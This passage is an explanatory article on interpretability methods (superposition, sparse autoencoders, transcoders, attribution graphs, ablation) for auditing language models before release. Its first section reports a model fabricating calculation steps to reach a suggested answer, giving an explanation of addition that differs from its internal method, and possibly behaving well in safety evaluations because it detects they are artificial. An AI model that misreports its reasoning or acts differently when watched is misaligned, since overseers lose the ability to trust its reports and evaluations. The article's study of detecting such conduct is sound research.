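# Interpretability for auditing language models before release: features and circuits for rhyme planning and theory of mind

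## What can an auditor learn by looking inside a language model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model does by examining its internal workings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, need this kind of study because nobody writes their rules by hand. Developers set up a network of simple arithmetic units, and a training process adjusts billions of numbers in it until the network predicts text well. Developers can see all of these numbers afterwards, but there are no labels to explain what each one does.

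Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious end of the field, aims to reverse-engineer the procedures a network learned in training by working out what its internal quantities represent and how one leads to the next. Much of the published work concerns small puzzles, such as how a model finds a rhyme or adds two numbers. But some developers have begun to use similar tools on new models shortly before release, hoping to catch deception and other faults that ordinary testing might miss. How much these audits can reveal depends partly on how a language model computes.

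### From a prompt to the next word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. If each word and the colon count as one token, this prompt has ten. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and then works only with those lists.

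These lists pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running activation at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the start, the stream at "Dallas" encodes little more than which token it is. By the last layer, the stream at the final token, "is", has to hold enough information to pick out "Austin".

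Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only part that can do so: without it, nothing about "Dallas" or "capital" would ever reach "is". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, which some authors call a feed-forward network) then works on each position separately, using a bank of units called neurons, each of which produces a single number. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the arithmetic for layer $l$ in two lines, here with the MLP under its usual name:

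$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The plus signs mean that each part of the layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, though a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. The final list is therefore the starting list plus the sum of these contributions, and a researcher can ask how far each one pushed towards "Austin".

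The model multiplies the last list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

### Why a concept is rarely one neuron

Researchers have tried to read these numbers by looking for neurons that each represent a single concept, such as Texas. This mostly failed, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. Each pattern is a direction in a space with one axis per neuron. An activation is a point in that space, and a concept is present to the extent that the activation lies along the concept's direction.

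A toy case shows how four concepts can share three neurons.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chair | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| bread | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Texas | −1 | −1 | 1 |

An auditor can check for a concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's row, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A concept counts as present if its total is above zero. If only Texas is present, the activation is (−1, −1, 1). The total for Texas is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the total for each of the other concepts is −1, so the check correctly finds only Texas. Neuron 3 alone would not have been enough to identify Texas, because it is also positive for cat.

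Packing four concepts into three numbers makes them interfere with one another. If cat is present at full strength and Texas at one fifth, the activation is (0.8, 0.8, 1.2). The check for Texas then gives −0.8 − 0.8 + 1.2 = −0.4, so it misses Texas even though Texas is present. If all four concepts are present equally, they cancel to zero and none can be detected. The scheme works well only when few concepts are active at once, so an auditor looking for a weakly active concept has reason to worry that stronger ones will hide it.

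*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic's researchers, studied networks small enough to show exactly how one neuron comes to respond to many concepts, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In full-sized models, a feature is a direction, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable concept. Researchers recover features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of many.

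It is less certain how well the hypothesis fits large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in May 2024, describes superposition as a useful working theory that has had little testing so far. It adds that some concepts may plausibly occupy a region with several dimensions, in which case a single direction would capture only part of the concept.

### What a behavioural test can miss

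Most safety testing ignores the model's internals. A tester gives the model prompts and grades its outputs. This approach has the large advantage of measuring what people care about. One harmful output proves that the model can produce harmful outputs, even if nobody understands how its neurons work.

A good output is hard to interpret because different computations can produce the same text. The model might reach "Austin" by two steps of inference, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, left over from a similar sentence in the training data. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes operating at once in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one path through features for Texas and direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin ones. (Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), presents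 the model as combining facts instead of reciting a memorised answer, and leaves out the direct connections.) The difference matters when an auditor wants to predict the answer to a question nobody has tried, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin doesn't help the model with a new city.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be convincing but wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model added 36 and 59. Internally, one pathway estimated a total near 92 while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This mismatch need not mean that the model was concealing its method, because it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written and learned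 to do sums separately, with no pressure for the two to agree.

In a harder case, the researchers asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, and suggested an answer in the prompt. The model wrote out steps that looked like a calculation, but the internal trace showed that it started from the suggested answer and chose an intermediate number that would lead there. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that the model did compute the square root of 64. The researchers confirmed this difference from behaviour alone by changing the suggested answer, which changed the written reasoning in the cosine case but not in the square-root case. A well-chosen behavioural test can therefore distinguish two internal routes, though here the researchers relied on the internal evidence to choose the test.

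An auditor can also find concepts that a model represents but doesn't mention. If a model detects signs that a scenario is artificial, it may behave well for that reason, and the tester will see only the good behaviour. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's activations sometimes encode concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations. Removing those representations could bring out harmful tendencies that the test had not shown.

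### Amodei's claim

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this problem to argue against relying on pre-release testing alone. He compares a model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally while a part inside is close to failing. Someone who opened the watch might see the weakness, which can't be heard from outside.

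Amodei writes in the essay that Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of features in Claude and has moved on to mapping the circuits behind behaviours such as rhyming, reasoning about theory of mind, and answering multi-step questions like the one about Dallas. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or know. He adds that the company has begun to use interpretability techniques to improve its safeguards and to audit new models before release. The audits look for deception, scheming, power-seeking and any tendency to behave differently when being evaluated.

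The audits and the work on rhyming and theory-of-mind circuits share a common family of methods, but Amodei does not write that these circuits play any part in the audits. He also makes a larger claim, that researchers could deduce what a model would do in a situation they cannot stage, but qualifies it with "in principle."

The public evidence for the examples is also uneven. Lindsey and colleagues cover the Dallas question and rhyming in detail, including signs that the model picks candidate rhymes before it starts a line. No comparable Anthropic work on theory of mind has surfaced. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers, lists them up to July 2026, and none of the titles mentions the subject. The closest is probably *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which reports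 representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Representing fear or joy is quite different from tracking what a character in a story falsely believes. Anthropic may well have described the circuit in unpublished work or in a paper with another title. For now, the available account of such a mechanism comes from researchers outside the company, whose *Language Models Use Lookbacks* (2025) traces how a model retrieves a character's beliefs.

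### From a concept to a verdict on safety

If an auditor reports a "deception feature" in a new model, the auditor could mean that the activations contain information about deception, that this information changes what the model does, or that the model is dangerous. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Finding the concept is the easiest part. In the simplest method, which the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates with an imaginary three-neuron model, researchers record the activations while the model processes text about cats and treat their average, say [0.8, 0, 0.35], as the cat direction. A classifier that reads information from activations in this way is called a probe. The result depends on the examples used, since a model might represent cats as pets in one direction and cats as a biological species in another. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information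 it reads. The activation at "Dallas" could contain facts about the city's weather or sports teams that have no influence on the answer "Austin". For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats probes only as clues. By its definition, a mechanistic explanation must predict new examples, and researchers must be able to test it by intervening.

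Showing that the model uses a concept therefore means changing it and watching the result. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt the model to name a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step to reach its answer on this prompt. The evidence would be weaker if the researchers had needed a very strong intervention, because a large enough disturbance can alter almost any output. Some of their other swaps did need a stronger intervention, particularly those that put in a place that was not a US state.

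A conclusion about safety requires more evidence than that. A deception feature should be active when a model summarises a novel about a con artist, where it would be a sign of reading comprehension. To treat the feature as a warning, an auditor has to show that it is active when the model is talking to its users, that it causes the model to mislead them, and that this happens beyond a single contrived prompt.

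A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a fraction of the mechanism. They warned that a search with no findings would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe, because there is a large chance that it missed the problem. In an invented example, an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and uses a method that catches one in four real faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault falls to 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. If the method caught nine in ten faults, the chance would fall to about 2%.

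## How is the internal feature for a concept found?

An auditor who wants to check a model for deception first has to find the direction in its activations that represents deception. One way is to collect texts that do and don't involve the concept and compare the activations they produce. This takes little compute and is accurate when good labelled examples exist. The other way is to train a second network to break activations into thousands of features, without specifying them in advance, and then work out what each one responds to. This can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but researchers disagree about whether the features are real and how useful they are.

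### Starting from labelled examples

The simplest method that uses labelled texts subtracts one average activation from another. To find the Texas direction in the toy model with three neurons, an auditor would average the activations for texts about Texas, say (−0.5, −0.7, 1.1), and subtract the average for other texts, say (0.3, 0.1, 0.3). The difference is (−0.8, −0.8, 0.8), which points the same way as the Texas row of the toy table, (−1, −1, 1). Subtracting removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, which the plain average in Astral Codex Ten's cat example would have kept.

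In symbols, with a bar for an average and plus and minus signs for texts with and without the concept:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

To detect the concept in a new activation $h$, the auditor computes the dot product $h \cdot w$, as in the toy model. To steer the model, the auditor replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

Another method trains a linear probe on the same examples. Training adjusts $w$ until $h \cdot w$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 for texts with the concept and near 0 for the rest. The probe can rely on any cue that separates the two sets, including an accidental one.

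A language model can write the examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 72 passages for each of 500 concepts, and paired them with 72 ordinary responses from the model under study. Their test set also contained passages that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, such a passage might discuss savings banks, and a method that responds only to the word "bank" would wrongly flag it.

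This method works for concepts that an auditor can name and illustrate. Deception is harder to find this way because the auditor needs deceptive and honest responses that are otherwise alike.

### Learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a large supply of activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one number per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

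$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each $W$ is a table of weights and each $b$ a list of constants, and training sets them all. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how strongly that feature is active. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training tries to minimise, averaged over many activations:

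$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of $z$ and multiplies the total by a constant, $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss. This pushes the network to reconstruct each activation from only a few features.

In the toy model, the simple check missed the Texas concept in the activation (0.8, 0.8, 1.2), where Texas was weak and cat was much stronger. An SAE can find both concepts because its encoder has its own constants. In this example, each encoder row is a quarter of its concept's direction, the decoder uses the directions themselves, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero.

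| Feature | Direction | $W_{\text{enc}}h$ | $b_{\text{enc}}$ | Sum | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| chair | (1, −1, −1) | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| bread | (−1, 1, −1) | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Texas | (−1, −1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The decoder then computes 1.0 × (1, 1, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, −1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2), which is the original activation. (These weights were picked to make the answer exact. A trained SAE only gets close.)

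The penalty can still remove Texas. The full answer has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 1.2λ. An SAE that dropped Texas and set cat to 0.93 would have an error of about 0.11 and a penalty of 0.93λ. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.12 for the full answer and 0.20 for the shorter one, so training favours keeping Texas. If λ is 1, the losses are 1.20 and 1.04, so training favours dropping Texas, and a faint sign of deception could be lost in the same way.

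Real SAEs are far larger. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues expanded each activation of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active on a typical token. Training used 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Some designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries in $z$.

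A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes it as a replacement for an MLP that predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore stand in for a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the activation at one point in the model. This makes transcoders useful for building attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others on a prompt.

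### Giving a feature a name

Training leaves the researcher with thousands of numbered features and no names. The usual first step is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and look for what they share. Because there are too many features to read by hand, researchers give these texts to a language model and ask it for a description. They can then score the description. In the procedure that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used, the language model estimates how active the feature will be on unlabelled passages, and the score is the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values. (Natural language autoencoders, a different tool, skip individual features and put a whole activation into words.)

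Such a description covers what switches a feature on, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. To find the words that a feature directly promotes, a researcher can multiply its direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score its next token. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". But by their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of words. They set the cut-offs partly by inspection, so the exact share means little, but many features clearly have no simple meaning as output words. Some may instead affect what the next layer attends to.

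As with the Dallas features, the best way to check a label is to change the feature. In the toy example, raising Texas from 0.2 to 2 turns the activation into (−1, −1, 3). With a real SAE, the researcher also adds back whatever the reconstruction missed, so that only the feature changes. If the label is right, a model asked for a poem should start mentioning Texas. Liu and Deng tested the opposite change by switching off features that promote coherent words. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the setting, this changed the expected word's score more than switching off another feature of similar strength did.

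Hanna and Ameisen tested both kinds of change on the choice between "a" and "an". A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to produce one of them before it reaches "accountant". In Alibaba's Qwen-3 models they found transcoder features for the coming word, identified by the words the features promote and the texts that activate them most. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". On examples where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made it much better, while multiplying random features didn't help. There was almost no effect where the right answer was "a", probably because the models produce "a" by default. These results support the label well, but only for sentences where the default is wrong.

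A failed steering test is harder to interpret. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the share of features that did not respond to steering at any strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36 of a nine-billion-parameter model. The researchers had already picked these features for their connection to a task. Some may have been mislabeled, but others may have needed stronger steering.

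### Are the features real?

Labels for abstract concepts can be badly wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, as earlier researchers had done to identify "reasoning features". They took the top 100 features in each of 22 setups and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the setup.

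For 248 features that had passed this test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to write text that contained no reasoning but would activate the feature, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. All 248 failed this second test. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". According to the paper, the sparsity penalty favours such cues because a single feature can capture a recurring phrase, while reasoning varies so much that capturing it would take many features.

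The standard was strict, since the 45% to 90% includes features that responded only weakly to the inserted words, and Gemini had up to ten rounds to find its counterexamples. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models represent reasoning across many features together. But the danger for an audit is that a "deception feature" found by comparing deceptive with honest text might respond to words like "secretly" and not activate when a model misleads someone in neutral language.

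Even a feature with a good label can miss some examples of its concept. Suppose an SAE has one feature for US states and another for Texas. Both should be active on a text about Texas, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ if each has strength 1. But the SAE can include the general "US state" direction in the Texas feature and leave the state feature off. This absorption reduces the penalty to λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one concept is a special case of another. The state feature then activates correctly for every state except Texas, and a general feature for lying could similarly miss one particular kind of lie. A related problem is splitting, in which a concept is divided among several narrow features and no single feature covers it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature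 Selection* (2026) finds that picking features by their statistical scores alone gives weaker steering than is possible, and suggests adding the related features produced by splitting.

The features may also depend on arbitrary details of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on less data rebuilt activations almost as well, but for Gemma-2-2B only 2% of features closely matched the reference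 after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

This instability may be less serious than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the unstable features carried little information and fell into groups that recurred from run to run. On that view, two SAEs can capture the same information but divide it into features differently. Treating any one feature as a unit that the model itself uses would still be a mistake, at least until the feature has turned up in a second SAE.

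Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known directions, using artificial activations that each combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variation, which would normally count as a decent result. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common directions. This is worrying for auditors, since signs of misconduct are presumably rare in the data used to train an SAE.

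They then trained SAEs on real activations while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything real. The result doesn't mean that trained features are random, because the rest of each SAE was still free to learn.

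However, some evidence suggests that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does find some structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a fully random one of the same size and average sparsity. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher, on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. The control was imperfect, because 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set it up, but a gap of that size would still be hard to explain if training had found no structure.

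### Do simpler methods work as well?

An auditor might not care whether a feature is real as long as it helps. Wu and colleagues tested how well SAEs help with detecting and steering concepts by comparing them with simpler methods on two Gemma-2 models. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, a language model judged whether the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and a poor mark on any of these lowered the whole score.

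| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its automated label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, so bad labels explain much of the original poor score. But counting words, which requires no access to the model's internals, did about as well, so the detection test was probably too easy to show how much that access helps. In the more informative steering test, simply asking the model to include the concept beat every method that edits activations. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so a direction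 that detects a concept well can still be poor at changing what the model writes.

Defenders of SAEs replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) showed that results improve if researchers first discard features with little effect on the expected output words. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose labels by matching features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 on the same model, though prompting remained better. This is a real improvement on 0.165, but the comparison somewhat favors SAEs because the researchers kept only the best-matching features and the tags were simpler concepts than the original labels, which helped prompting too. Their method also needs labelled data, and the main attraction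 of SAEs was that they didn't.

Prompting doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what a model represents without asking it. For that purpose, a 2025 result from Smith and colleagues is more damaging to the case for SAE features. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They expected SAE features to generalize better to new jailbreaks, because a few clean concepts should leave less room for accidental cues. Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples well, and combinations of about twenty features fitted those but did worse on the new ones. The SAE's reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

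The team decided to put less work into SAEs, citing this result and other groups' failures. Another group of researchers describes a similar experience in the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. SAEs looked promising at first, but their advantage vanished each time the group found a strong simple method to compare them with.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference, arguing that even a perfect SAE might have done worse than the probe, because nothing guarantees that a classifier works better on new data when it relies on a few understandable concepts. This seems right, and Smith and colleagues concede that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. But they had chosen a task that matters for safety and on which they expected SAEs to do well, so the failure is still evidence against SAEs as a practical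 tool.

### The dispute in late 2026

The evidence now weighs heavily against the original hope that an SAE would produce a complete list of a model's concepts. In November, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reported that its procedure failed to name more than nine in ten of the features it sampled. Research from the second half of 2026 deals mostly with narrower questions, such as which features steer well and which ones recur.

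A list of concepts might not be enough to describe what a model represents. A model that reads "the actor will see the chef" has to track who sees whom, and a list containing "actor", "see" and "chef" doesn't record that. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models tie each concept to a role, such as subject or object. On short strings of digits and simple sentences, they used this one assumption to construct working probes and SAEs. If the assumption holds more widely, SAE features could be real and still leave out much of what a model represents.

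SAEs still have a more modest use as a source of leads to investigate. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training their probes, so the SAE probably contributed to the probes' success. But SAEs may not be needed for this, since other researchers have found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda has moved his team at Google DeepMind, which produced the negative results, towards methods shown to work on concrete safety tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet where simple steering worked better than more complex techniques.

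When an auditor can illustrate a concept with clean examples, a probe or a difference of means is the better choice on current evidence. The strongest remaining case for SAEs is for concepts where such examples are hard to get. Marks describes a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it expects the user to believe. When the two answers coincide, the text is the same, so no set of labels can separate the two cases, but a feature found without labels might. One reader of the exchange doubted that this would come up much in practice, because researchers could put a lot of effort into creating the missing examples.

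## How are features traced into a circuit, and how is the circuit tested?

Circuit tracing estimates how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. This is necessary because features for Dallas, Texas and Austin could all be active on one prompt without any of them contributing to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt and a single output token.

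### Replacing the MLPs

An MLP's output isn't a simple sum of contributions from its inputs, and its neurons are hard to read. The method therefore replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell}$ the list of feature activations there, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output is $\hat{y}^{\ell}$:

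$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because each feature can write to many layers at once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the shorter graph hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model uses this chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

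The substitution loses a good deal. With 10 million features, the transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers calculate what the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on the others, and the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. This match doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes supply whatever it fails to capture, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*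 (2026) points out.

### Computing and pruning the graph

After these changes, only multiplication and addition lie between one feature and the next, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its direct effect per unit of activation. The direct effect covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention that doesn't pass through another feature.

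Suppose that a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin", has four inputs. The numbers here are invented.

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 50% |
| say a capital | 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 10% |
| error node | | | 0.2 | 10% |

The edges into the "say Austin" feature add up to 2.0, which is the feature's activation if it exceeds the threshold. A tenth of that total comes from an error node, and nobody can tell what the node represents.

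The direct edge makes Dallas look unimportant. But if Dallas provides 80% of the input to Texas, it also has an influence of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through Texas, for a total of 0.5. The algorithm does this calculation for paths of every length. It takes the absolute value of each edge, scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and puts them in a matrix $A$. Two-step paths are then in $A^2$, three-step paths in $A^3$, and the total influence is

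$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of it, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Two scores describe how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only along paths without error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and ordinary transcoders had 0.37, though their completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). Pruning lowers both scores. On another prompt, the default settings cut a graph from 236 nodes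 to 55, which lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt that asked for an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the task. They tried to automate this step but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, so the published diagrams depend partly on their judgement.

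### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues' diagram for the Dallas prompt has two main branches. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features; in the other, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. Both branches promote "Austin", directly and through "say Austin" features. A weaker connection, the shortcut mentioned earlier, runs straight from Dallas to Austin.

Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas, as the first section described. The diagram also predicts that suppressing Dallas will leave "say a capital" largely unchanged, and that suppressing "capital" will leave Texas largely unchanged. The researchers confirmed both predictions in Claude itself. These selective effects are better evidence for the diagram than the loss of the answer "Austin", which almost any damage to the model could have caused.

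Replacing the Texas features with California ones from the Oakland prompt tests the middle step. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento". So the later steps use a representation of the state to find the capital, and the shortcut from Dallas to Austin didn't prevent the change at the swap strength used here.

The interventions are less independent of the graph than they seem. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, the researchers have to choose a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance and hold them fixed. Direct effects within the range are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so the real tests are the indirect effects in later layers and the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative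 values because setting them to zero changed too little. However, Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects.

### Removing a component

Ablation tests a component by removing it, which means setting its output either to zero or to its average over many prompts. The average is usually safer because the component may never output zero in normal use. If the model's output changes, the model needed that component on that prompt. If it doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other components can do the same job.

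Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a clear case of such redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Six neurons in six different layers promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage. Removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original predictions (identical predictions would give zero), whereas removing six random neurons changed little. When the researchers instead kept the six neurons, along with four that are active on most text, and removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. So the six neurons are close to sufficient for this behaviour as well as necessary, at least within those layers.

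Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use scores for both properties. Let $m$ be some measure of the behaviour, such as how far the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, with averages taken over many examples,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

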